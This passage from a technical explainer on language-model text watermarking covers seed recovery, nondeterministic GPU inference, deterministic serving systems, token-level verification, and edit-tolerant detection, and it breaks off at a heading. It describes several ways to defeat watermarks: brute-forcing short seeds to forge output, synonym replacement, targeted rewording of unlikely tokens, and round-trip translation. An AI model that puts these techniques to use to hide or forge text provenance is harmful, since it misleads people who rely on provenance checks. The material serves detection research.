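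Short seeds are also easy to find. An outsider with the model, a prompt and one unaltered reply can search for the seed in the same quick way that a detector searches a large family of seeds. Trying all 32-bit seeds takes about seven minutes at ten million seeds a second, and a reply of 30 tokens with 2 bits each will normally match only the right seed. Researchers have recovered seeds of this length from generated images. The outsider can then forge the provider's output for any prompt. The same search for a 128-bit seed would take about 10¹⁹ years, even at a trillion seeds a second.

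Christ and colleagues prove that no such watermark can stay secret from someone with unlimited computing power. By trying every possible key, that person could distinguish the watermarked model from the original with only a moderate number of samples. They note that replacing the generator with a long secret list of truly random numbers, each used only once, avoids this for a limited number of replies.

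### What a match proves

When these conditions hold, a match multiplies the odds that the text came from the recorded run rather than an independent writer by 2ˢ. Suppose the odds before the test were a million to one against. A match on the stock answer, which has 1 bit of surprisal, only brings them to 500,000 to one against. A match on a text with 70 bits of surprisal brings them to about a quadrillion to one in favour.

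Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, write that watermarks can essentially "prove — rather than predict" where a text came from. That is fair for an exact match on a long, varied text. The chance of a coincidental match is 2⁻³⁶⁰, but the chance that an accusation is wrong is much larger, because a mislabelled record, a leaked seed or a dishonest employee is far more likely than luck to cause a false match.

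An exact match identifies the origin of a text, however many people pass it on. If one person asks a model for a product review and emails it to a friend, who posts it online, the test gives the same result for both copies. It doesn't show who asked for the review, who posted it, or whether the person who posted it knew that a model wrote it. If every request uses the same seed, two students who send the same essay question receive the same essay, and the test cannot show which of them requested the copy a teacher found. Using a fresh seed for each request and storing it with the account that made the request would narrow the search to one account, though other people may have used that account or copied the text from its owner.

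A failed match is much weaker evidence. Unedited text is sure to match only if the rerun reproduces every token, and small numerical differences between machines can prevent that. A token-by-token comparison can also fail because, as Golowich and Moitra (2024) point out in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, converting tokens to text and back does not always recover the original tokens. The same letters can divide into tokens in more than one way. Comparing the texts letter by letter avoids this second problem.

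## When the same seed gives a different text

The exact-match test fails when the same model, prompt, settings and seed produce different texts, as they often do on ordinary servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable token without using random numbers. The replies should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. If one of these replies were the suspect text and another were the detector's rerun, the exact-match test would fail more than 92% of the time, even though neither had been edited.

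The 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where they gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. If a machine could keep only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Each addition can lose a little this way, and the total loss depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers.

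Most language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

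A model adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score, and the order of these additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide up the work in whichever way is fastest for the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the processor's cores can compute whole sums. In a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

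Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the differences to parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the kernels that a language model normally uses to generate text don't add numbers in the order they arrive. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result each time. The lab's case is convincing because removing the dependence on batch size was enough to make all 1,000 Feynman replies identical.

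Hardware and batch size can also change the text. Yuan and colleagues ran one model on a set of mathematics problems in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. At temperature zero, answers to over 90% of the problems differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles both the memory and the time needed. Storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32 kept the figure below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

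### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding errors don't change the text, because the choice of token is rarely close enough for them to affect it. In the running example, "table" covers the interval from 0 to 0.5 and "shelf" comes next. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.501, the choice changes only when the random number lies between 0.5 and 0.501, which happens once in a thousand draws. Under Gumbel-max, the choice changes only when the two largest sums are almost equal, and at temperature zero, only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

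In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much probabilities vary. They used four models on four types of processor and ran each test 50 times. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99.

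This is awkward for exact matching, because the long, varied texts that give the strongest evidence are also the hardest to reproduce.

It is also unclear whether a provider could reduce the problem by choosing a particular batch size. Fu and colleagues found that larger batches made the probabilities vary more, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller ones.

Once a token changes, the model computes the next one from a different text. If "shelf" replaces "table", the next random number, 0.4896, applies to the probabilities that follow "She put the keys on the shelf", and it may no longer select "before". Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) measured this effect with 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each request alone, then ran them all again on a server that batched them together, and compared each request's two 512-token replies. The two replies typically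 matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some pairs matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to fix was attention, through which the model draws on earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 one time and into a different number of parts the next. The new kernel fixes the part size at 256, so it always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. In a speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with the new kernels, instead of the usual 26.

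The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have both adopted this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the main cause of the problem. A watermark needs repeatable random numbers as well as repeatable scores. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's ordinary sampling function could give different results in different batches, so its developers wrote a new one that computes Gumbel noise from the seed with a hash function.

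Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large sets of requests. A single request that needs a repeatable answer also slows the rest of its batch. The server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, then checks them by rerunning a fixed number of recent tokens through the model in a batch of constant size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It releases tokens to the user once the check reproduces them. If the check finds a difference, the system keeps the tokens before that point, takes the next one from the check, and generates the rest again. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. A provider that watermarks every reply would need all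 of them to be repeatable, which removes much of this advantage. With every request repeatable, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, and it had to regenerate at most 11% of its tokens.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that settles disputes by exact matching. Anyone who doubts a result can ask for a rerun, and if the output differs by even one byte, the operator loses a deposit. The service fixes the type of GPU, the software versions and the order in which numbers are added. In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 processors, a hash of the prompt, scores and tokens matched every time. The custom kernels ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. During testing, the developers traced some mismatches to faulty memory and responded by switching on error correction.

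None of the hashes from an H100 matched those from the older A100. The hash covers the scores, so differences of only about one part in ten million changed it, and many of the texts may still have been the same. But a provider that wants to be certain of reproducing a year-old reply would have to keep the old hardware as well as the old model.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang still give identical scores when more than the batch changes. A server may also process a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored calculations when two prompts begin the same way, or process a finished text all at once after generating it one token at a time. The table shows how many comparisons gave identical scores, down to the last bit, for the model Gemma3-4B. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention software.

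| System | Different batches | Prompt in pieces | All at once or token by token | Reused calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
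| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The deterministic modes did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where three of the four matched in every comparison. Scores can differ without changing any token, so these figures overstate how often the text would differ. The fourth column matters most to a detector, which can save time by running a suspect text through the model all at once.

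Vosti, the researchers' system, uses the same kernels and settings however busy the server is. A computer-checked proof shows that its scheduling and its reuse of stored calculations cannot change the scores if the compiler and the GPU work as expected. This guarantee does not hold across different types of hardware. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's ordinary mode.

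### Checking each token separately

Another approach is to design a test that tolerates small numerical differences. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR so that customers could check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The provider and the verifier share a seed. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's text through its own copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass. It then adds the Gumbel noise from the seed to these scores and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.

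The verifier computes each token's scores from the provider's preceding text, not from its own choices. If it would have produced "shelf" where the provider wrote "table", it counts one disagreement and keeps "table" when scoring the next token. One changed token therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison of everything after it.

Token-DiFR also measures how serious each disagreement is. If v is the token that the verifier would choose and c is the token that the provider claims, the score for that position is

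δ = (aᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (a_c + T·g_c)

Here a is the model's raw score for a token, g is the token's Gumbel noise and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the sums were 0.641 for "floor", −1.169 for "table" and −1.390 for "shelf", so a provider that claimed "table" instead of "floor" would score 0.641 + 1.169 = 1.81. Rounding usually changes a token only when two sums are almost equal, so the disagreements it causes tend to have small scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, about one token in a thousand scored above 0.15 when the seed was right, and one in ten scored above 2.16 when it was wrong.

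Some samplers discard unlikely tokens before they choose. If the verifier's settings would have discarded the claimed token, δ is infinite, so the method caps it at a maximum value. It then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest. For Qwen3-30B, a batch of 10 tokens made with the wrong seed scored higher than an honest batch about 87% of the time, rising to 98% with 30 tokens and 99.99% with 100.

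The earlier figure of over 98% agreement between two honest parties varied with their setups. Agreement was nearly 100% on matching equipment and lowest, at 95%, when the two sides used different serving software for Qwen3-30B. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because many tokens are so predictable that the random numbers hardly affect which one is chosen.

High agreement on single tokens is still compatible with a very low chance of matching a whole text. If each token agrees with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a 200-token text matches in full with probability

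0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about one time in 57. At 95% agreement, the chance falls to about one in 29,000. For a 200-token text to match 99% of the time, no more than about one token in 20,000 could differ. The calculation is rough because disagreements cluster where the model is uncertain, so predictable texts match more often than this and varied ones less often. A test that counts matching tokens has a much easier job. In 200 tokens it would expect about 196 matches with the right seed and between 152 and 170 with the wrong one.

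Token-DiFR still needs the prompt, the model and the seed, and its designers meant it to tolerate rounding errors, not deliberate edits. Differences in the input that the user never sees can also distort its results. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offer Llama-3.1-8B, two had high scores, probably in large part because they used an older chat template with older hidden instructions.

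Speculative decoding can also make the same seed give a different text. In this technique, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. This leaves the output probabilities unchanged, but the software uses its random numbers differently. To repeat the run, a verifier would also need the small model and a record of how the system arrived at each token.

### The same letters, different tokens

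Even if a model is perfectly repeatable, a detector may not recover the tokens the model generated, because the same letters can come from different tokens. The detector has to divide the published text into tokens again, a step called retokenisation. This step always divides a given text in the same way, but the model might write "keys" either as one token or as "key" followed by "s".

Suppose the model uses the seed 1111 and begins its reply with "keys on", generated as the tokens "key", "s" and "on" using the random numbers 0.2343, 0.4896 and 0.9708. The detector reads "keys" as one token, so it pairs "keys" with 0.2343 and "on" with 0.4896. It also pairs every later token with the random number before the correct one. The model's probabilities can change as well, since "key" and "s" are a different input from "keys". A token-by-token test such as Token-DiFR would find disagreements throughout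 the rest of the text, unless the provider had supplied the original tokens or the test could realign the text with the random numbers.

The exact-match test avoids this problem if it compares letters rather than tokens. An accidental match then becomes very slightly more likely, because several token sequences can produce the same text. If the model writes "keys" as one token with probability 0.3 and as two with probability 0.005, the probability of those four letters is 0.305. Strictly, the surprisal of a published text should account for every way of dividing it into tokens, though one division usually has nearly all the probability.

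Comparing letters works only if both sides convert tokens to text the same way. Some tokens contain only part of a character, such as one piece of an emoji, and software may replace an incomplete character with a question-mark symbol. A website may also remove a space at the end of a line or turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. A provider can apply the same clean-up rules to both texts before comparing them, but it must decide in advance which differences to ignore.

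## What one edit does to the test

Any change to the text, even a stray space, makes the exact-match test fail. But the sampler chose each token with its own random number, so changing one token leaves the links between the other tokens and their numbers intact. Kuditipudi and colleagues randomly replaced, inserted or deleted tokens in texts from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. Their best detector, which can realign a text with the key sequence, still recognised 35-token texts after edits to between 40% and 50% of the tokens, at a threshold that would flag one unrelated text in a hundred.

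### How often a whole text survives

If an editor changes each token independently with probability e, a text of n tokens comes through unchanged with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Length | e = 0.1% | e = 1% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 200 tokens | 82% | 13% | 0.0035% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 0.0043% | 5 × 10⁻²¹% |

An edit rate of 5% is realistic. Golowich and Moitra argue that someone who wants to remove a watermark could easily replace 5% of the words with synonyms without doing much harm to the text. They also expect editors who only want to improve the writing to change a roughly constant share of it. Real edits tend to cluster, so more texts go unedited than the formula predicts, but every edited text still fails the test.

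The long texts that give the strongest evidence are therefore the least likely to match after editing. Suppose the model gave every token of a 200-token text a probability of 1/4, and an editor replaces ten of them without affecting the comparison at the other positions. The edited text fails the exact-match test, even though it still provides about 330 bits of evidence. An unrelated text with the same probabilities would agree with the seed's choices at 190 or more positions with a probability of only about 2⁻³³⁰, compared with 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ for all 200.

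### A changed bit and a shifted string

A model whose only tokens are 0 and 1 shows how much the kind of edit matters. Christ and Gunn describe a sampler for such a model that uses a string of random bits as its seed, one for each position, and biases each token towards its seed bit. If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.3, a seed bit of 0 always produces 0, and a seed bit of 1 produces 1 with probability 0.6, so the text and seed agree 80% of the time on average. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the text is a copy of the seed.

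Suppose the model is of this last kind and the seed is 1011001110001011.

| Text | Bits | Positions that agree with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1011001110001011 | 16 of 16 |
| Third bit changed | 1001001110001011 | 15 of 16 |
| 0 inserted at the front, last bit dropped | 0101100111000101 | 7 of 16 |

With one bit changed, the text still matches the seed at 15 of 16 positions. An unrelated string of 16 random bits would match at 15 or more only about once in 3,900 tries, so most of the evidence remains. The shifted text matches at only seven positions, and 77% of unrelated strings match at seven or more, so a position-by-position comparison makes it look unrelated to the seed. Yet it still contains the first 15 bits of the seed in the right order and is only one insertion and one deletion away from the original.

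### What each kind of edit leaves intact

Replacing a token keeps every other token in its place, but under Gumbel-max the new token does slightly more harm than a gap would. In the earlier example, "floor" won with a random number of 0.90, while "table" had only 0.20. If an editor changes "floor" to "table", the detector finds a low number, because a high one would probably have made "table" the winner. Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, analyses this effect with a score of −ln(1 − U) for each token, which averages 1 in unrelated text. "Floor" scores 2.30 and "table" 0.22. A replacement to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5 on average. The inverse transform has almost no such penalty if the provider shuffles the vocabulary. Kuditipudi and colleagues put it at about one divided by the vocabulary size.

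The strength of the remaining signal also depends on which words the editor changes. Ye's calculations assume that the choice of positions does not depend on the words there, and Ye warns that someone who keeps likely words and rewrites unlikely ones can weaken the signal further. Ordinary editing often does this, since editors tend to correct odd words, which provide the most evidence of the watermark. Golowich and Moitra point out that, in the extreme case where only a tiny fraction of the tokens had any real alternatives, an editor could remove the watermark completely by replacing just those tokens.

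An insertion or deletion leaves the surrounding words and their order unchanged, but pairs every later token with the wrong random number, as retokenisation can. Watermarks that store a message in blocks of bits have the same weakness. *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one insertion or deletion usually ruins the rest of the block.

Replacing one word with another can also shift the text after it, because the two words may have different numbers of tokens. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares how six language models divide the same words. All six treat "model" as one token, but "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for OPT and three for TinyLlama. If an editor replaced "model" with "watermark" in a text from TinyLlama, every later token would move two places. Experiments that edit tokens directly can miss this shift. *Optimal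 Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) avoids the problem by converting the edited tokens to text and back before running the detector.

Cropping the end of a text leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions, while cropping the start shifts them all by the same amount. Either way, a detector can find the excerpt by trying every starting position. If 50 bits remain of a 200-bit text from the binary model above, the detector has 151 positions to try. The chance that 50 unrelated bits match at any of them is at most 151 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in seven trillion.

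Paraphrasing combines all these edits. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) separates it into rewording, reordering and dividing the text into different units, and tests each separately. Paraphrases vary widely in how much of the original wording they keep. Kuditipudi and colleagues used a program to translate watermarked English into French and back, and found that large chunks often came through unchanged, which was enough for detection. Translation through Russian did more damage, and only their most edit-tolerant detector still worked reliably. They checked the meaning of only a few translations, so some may have been too garbled to publish.

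A complete rewrite keeps the meaning but breaks every link between words and random numbers. Some watermarks therefore put the signal in the meaning. The model drafts several versions of a sentence, and the provider keeps one whose meaning, expressed as a list of numbers, falls in a region that the key selects. For watermarks in the choice of words, Ye concludes that unless something limits how heavily people edit, no test can rule out that every document in a collection began as the model's output.

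### How far one edit spreads

The effect of one edit also depends on what the detector compares. In free regeneration, which reruns the prompt without using the published text, replacing one published token produces only one disagreement. A rounding error in the rerun has a larger effect because it can change most of the tokens that follow.

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, scores each token given the published text before it, so a rounding error causes only one disagreement. Replacing a token may cause a few more, where the changed context alters a close choice between tokens. After an insertion, the rest of the text scores as though the seed were wrong.

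The table compares both methods with a cryptographic hash of the whole text, which spreads the damage furthest.

| Comparison | Published token replaced | Token inserted in the published text | Rounding changes a token in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free regeneration, position by position | One disagreement | Later positions agree only by coincidence | Most later tokens may differ |
| Token by token, given the published text so far | One disagreement, sometimes a few more | Later tokens agree only as often as with a wrong seed | One disagreement |
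| Hash of the whole text | No match | No match | No match |

Hashing each sentence separately makes the test less fragile. Suppose a 200-token text consists of ten 20-token sentences, and an editor changes 5% of the tokens at random without merging or splitting sentences. Each sentence has a 36% chance of surviving unchanged, so the chance that at least one survives is about 99%, compared with 0.0035% for the whole text. At 2 bits per token, a surviving sentence has about 40 bits of surprisal. A match is therefore strong evidence if the text is compared with one stored reply, but much weaker evidence if it is compared with a trillion.

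### When one letter changes every later token

An extra letter in an English word usually changes that word's tokens but not those of the next words. DNA has no spaces, so an inserted base can change the tokens all the way down the sequence. Genomic language models generate sequences of the four bases A, C, G and T, and many use tokens of exactly six bases. The sequence ACGTAC GGATCC TTGACA has three such tokens. Inserting a T at the front gives TACGTA CGGATC CTTGAC A, which has none of the original tokens.

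Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, tested whether a watermark can survive such an edit. They used Google's SynthID in two genomic models, Carbon-500M and GENERator-v2. SynthID computes 30 bits for each candidate token from a secret key, the candidate and the four tokens before it, so the bits don't depend on the token's position number. It favours candidates with more 1s. About 74% of the bits were 1s in a typical watermarked sequence, compared with 50% by chance.

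Aligning tokens "cannot repair" an inserted base, the researchers write, because no token sequence survives to be aligned. The bases themselves are still there, so the detector divides the DNA into tokens again from every possible starting base, on both strands, in windows of 384, 768, 1,536 and 3,072 bases. A test sequence of 3,456 bases has 16,136 such windows. The detector takes the window whose match is least likely to have arisen by chance and multiplies that probability by 16,136 to allow for the search. It reports a watermark if the result is at most 0.01.

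The main test used 1,544 prompts, with two watermarked sequences per prompt from each model. The detector found all 3,088 sequences from each model, both before and after a single base was substituted, inserted or deleted. For unmarked sequences, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate was at most 0.85%, although one control that used the wrong key reached 1.015%, just over the 1% target.

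The strength of the evidence, measured as the number of zeros in the best window's probability, fell by very different amounts:

| Edit | Median strength, Carbon | Median strength, GENERator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 792.9 | 799.7 |
| One substitution | 777.6 | 783.8 |
| One insertion | 441.8 | 443.1 |
| One deletion | 437.7 | 438.5 |

The position of the edit explains the drop of about 45%. An insertion at a random point typically leaves three quarters of the sequence on one side. If the detector reads the full window in the way that suits the longer side, the other quarter adds nothing beyond chance, and the excess of 1s falls to three quarters of its former size. Strength grows roughly with the square of the excess, so it falls to about 0.75², or 56%, of its former value. When the edit falls near the middle, a shorter window that avoids it does better, and shorter windows gave the strongest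 evidence in almost half of the sequences with an insertion or deletion.

Provatas and colleagues then added more random edits. With 61 edits per sequence, or 2% of its length, the detector missed only one sequence in any of the tests. At 5%, it found all but one of the sequences with substitutions and about 93% of those with insertions or deletions. At 10%, the figures fell to about 19% and 5%.

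The survival formula helps explain the collapse under substitutions. A token keeps its signal only if its own six bases and the 24 before it are all intact. At a 5% substitution rate, 0.95³⁰ or 21% of tokens keep their signal, but at 10% only 4% do. A window can still carry signal when some of its tokens are damaged, because those tokens add random bits that dilute the excess of 1s without cancelling it.

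These sequences started with a strength of about 800, far above the 6.21 needed for detection, so they could lose most of it and still be detected. A shorter sequence would have a smaller margin, and the researchers did not test how short one could be and remain detectable. They also did not test an editor who knows how the detector works and chooses the most damaging places to edit. Carbon learned mainly from the data used for GENERator-v2, so the close agreement between the two models is weaker confirmation than agreement between models trained on different data would be.

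### Partial agreement and lost positions

A test that tolerates edits has to give credit for partial agreement and find where the surviving tokens belong. Partial credit is simple when nothing has moved. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes experiments that hide 256 bits in each image and count the watermark as present if at least 75% of them are correct, halfway between chance and perfect recovery. Random bits would pass this test less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. For the 16-bit text, the same rule requires 12 matching bits. It accepts the text with one changed bit, but it also accepts one unrelated string in 26, so short texts need a stricter threshold.

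One way to deal with lost positions is not to use them. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises a text by adding up one list of numbers for each token, regardless of the token's position. The paper proves that the summary changes at most in proportion to the number of edits, so the signal fades gradually.

A detector that relies on positions has to search for the right alignment after an edit, and each alignment it allows gives unrelated texts another chance to pass. If it accepts any string that one deletion and one insertion can turn into the 16-bit seed, 133 of the 65,536 possible strings pass (about one in 493), including the shifted text. With a 200-bit seed, the same rule accepts about 20,000 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the chance of an accidental match is only about 2⁻¹⁸⁶.

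## Scoring agreement with the seed and aligning the text

In 2023, Kuditipudi and colleagues published a watermark whose detector counts partial agreement and searches for the text's lost position in the key. It works with a full vocabulary, and the detector needs only the text, the key sequence and the model's tokeniser, which divides text into tokens. The detector scores each pairing of a token with a random number from the key, finds the alignment of text and key with the best total score, and checks how often random keys score as well.

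### A cost for each token

The key sequence is a list of n random elements. To write each token, the provider passes the next element and the model's probabilities to a decoder, a fixed rule that returns one token. If the text is longer than the key, the provider returns to the first element and reuses the key. The decoder can be either the inverse transform or Gumbel-max, and both make the watermark distortion-free for texts no longer than the key.

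In the inverse-transform version, each element is a uniform random number u, and the key also includes one random shuffle of the vocabulary. Suppose the shuffled order is "shelf", "floor", "table", with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A u of 0.62 then selects "table". The detector has the shuffled order but not the probabilities. It scales the order so that the first token has position 0 and the last has position 1, then scores the token by the distance between its position and u, here 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Low values of u tend to select early tokens and high values late ones, whatever the prompt was, so the detector doesn't need the prompt or the model. With a large vocabulary, the distance averages 1/3 for unrelated text and falls close to 0 where the model had many equally likely options.

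In the Gumbel-max version, each element of the key holds a separate number U for every token in the vocabulary, and the cost of a token is ln(1 − U). This is the negative of Ye's score, so a better fit means a lower cost. This version needs a much bigger key. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a key of 256 elements contains 12.8 million numbers, compared with 256 numbers and one shuffle for the inverse transform. However, a generator can compute either key from a short seed.

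### Lining up the text with the key

Adding up costs position by position stops working when somebody inserts or deletes a token. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore use a form of edit distance, the Levenshtein cost, which lets the detector skip a token or a number for a fixed charge γ. Let c(i, j) be the cost of pairing token i with number j, and let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost for the first i tokens and the first j numbers. Then

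D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j−1) + c(i, j),  D(i−1, j) + γ,  D(i, j−1) + γ }

The first option pairs the token with the number. The second skips the token, as if an editor had inserted it, and the third skips the number, as if an editor had deleted its token. When one sequence is empty, the cost is γ for each element of the other.

In the earlier example with a two-token model, the seed 1111 gave the numbers 0.2343, 0.4896, 0.9708 and 0.2452, and the model wrote 0, 0, 1, 0. Suppose an editor inserts a 1 at the front and drops the last token, leaving 1, 0, 0, 1. The position-by-position differences between the edited text and the seed's numbers add up to 2.98, which is worse than the average of 2 for an unrelated text. The table shows the lowest costs with γ = 0.4, the penalty that Kuditipudi and colleagues used with the inverse transform.

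| Tokens so far | No numbers | up to 0.2343 | up to 0.4896 | up to 0.9708 | up to 0.2452 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 | 1.600 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.766 | 0.910 | 0.829 | 1.229 |
| 1 0 | 0.800 | 0.634 | 1.034 | 1.229 | 1.074 |
| 1 0 0 | 1.200 | 1.034 | 1.124 | 1.524 | 1.474 |
| 1 0 0 1 | 1.600 | 1.434 | 1.524 | 1.153 | 1.553 |

The lowest total, in the bottom right corner, is 1.553. The path that gives it first skips the inserted 1, which brings the running total to 0.400. It then pairs the two zeros with 0.2343 and 0.4896 (running totals 0.634 and 1.124), pairs the final 1 with 0.9708 (1.153), and skips the last number (1.553). This restores all three surviving pairs from the original text.

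Skipping can also lower the cost for unrelated texts, so the average of 2 is no longer a fair comparison. A smaller γ tolerates more edits but gives unrelated texts more ways to fit. For Gumbel-max, the researchers chose γ = 0, which makes skipping free. The detector still doesn't skip everything, because every pairing has a negative cost and lowers the total.

### Blocks, positions and random keys

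The detector has no record of which part of a document came from the model, or where in the key that part began. It therefore compares every block of k consecutive tokens with every stretch of k consecutive key elements and keeps the score of the closest match. One well-preserved passage of model output can be enough for detection, even in a long essay otherwise written by a person.

A text of m tokens has m − k + 1 blocks, the key has n starting positions because it wraps around, and each comparison fills a table of k² cells. The running time is therefore O(mnk²), meaning it grows at most in proportion to this product. For a 200-token text, a key of 256 elements and blocks of 50 tokens, the detector fills about 97 million cells. Treating the whole text as one block takes only about 10 million, because there is only one block to compare with the key.

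To judge the lowest cost, the detector draws T fresh random keys, repeats the whole search with each, and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of fresh keys that fit at least as well as the real key) / (T + 1)

If 3 of 999 fresh keys fit at least as well as the real key, p is 0.004. When the text is unrelated to the real key, that key is equally likely to rank anywhere among the fresh ones. A threshold of 0.01 therefore flags an unrelated text with probability at most 1%, whoever wrote it. This bound holds for any cost function, so a badly chosen one leads to missed watermarks but no extra false positives. The search over blocks and positions needs no separate correction because it is repeated for every fresh key.

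However, p can't fall below 1/(T + 1). An exact match on a varied 200-token text can have a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ of occurring by chance, but this test would need 999,999 fresh keys, and a repeat of the search for each, to report a p-value of one in a million.

In most of their experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues avoided the repeated searches by computing the costs of 5,000 human-written news passages once and ranking each watermarked text against them. This weakens the guarantee, because the p-value now comes from comparing the text with typical news writing. If a text repeats one word hundreds of times and that word happens to fall in the middle of the shuffled vocabulary, the word's average distance from a random number is 1/4 instead of 1/3, so the text looks watermarked. Testing the text with fresh keys would show that this was luck, because each key shuffles the vocabulary again,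 but comparing it with news passages would not.

### Starting at a random point

To vary its replies, the provider starts each one at a random position in the key, which allows at most n different replies to a prompt. The detector does no extra work because it tries every position anyway.

A user who keeps sending the same prompt will start to see repeats after about √n requests, long before all n replies have appeared. This is the same effect that gives a group of 23 people an even chance of including two with the same birthday. With 256 elements, the chance of a repeat within 20 requests is better than even. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) treats the number of allowed shifts as a separate setting, so a provider can also use fewer starting positions.

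Replies that start at different positions can still share random numbers. With 256 elements, two 100-token replies overlap somewhere in the key 78% of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that r replies of m tokens will together look almost like independent runs of the model if n is much larger than mr². For ten replies of 100 tokens, mr² is 10,000, and they timed their detectors with a key of that length on a laptop:

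| Sampling method | Skips allowed | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform | No | 0.004 |
| Inverse transform | Yes | 0.60 |
| Gumbel-max | No | 2.20 |
| Gumbel-max | Yes | 3.21 |

To make overlap rare, the key must be much larger than 10,000 elements. With exactly 10,000, at least two of the ten replies would still overlap about 61% of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes about 900,000 elements, and since running time grows in proportion to key length, the slowest search would then take almost five minutes. In practice, the researchers recommend a short key of about 256 elements because they saw no noticeable effect on text quality.

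### The 2023 experiments

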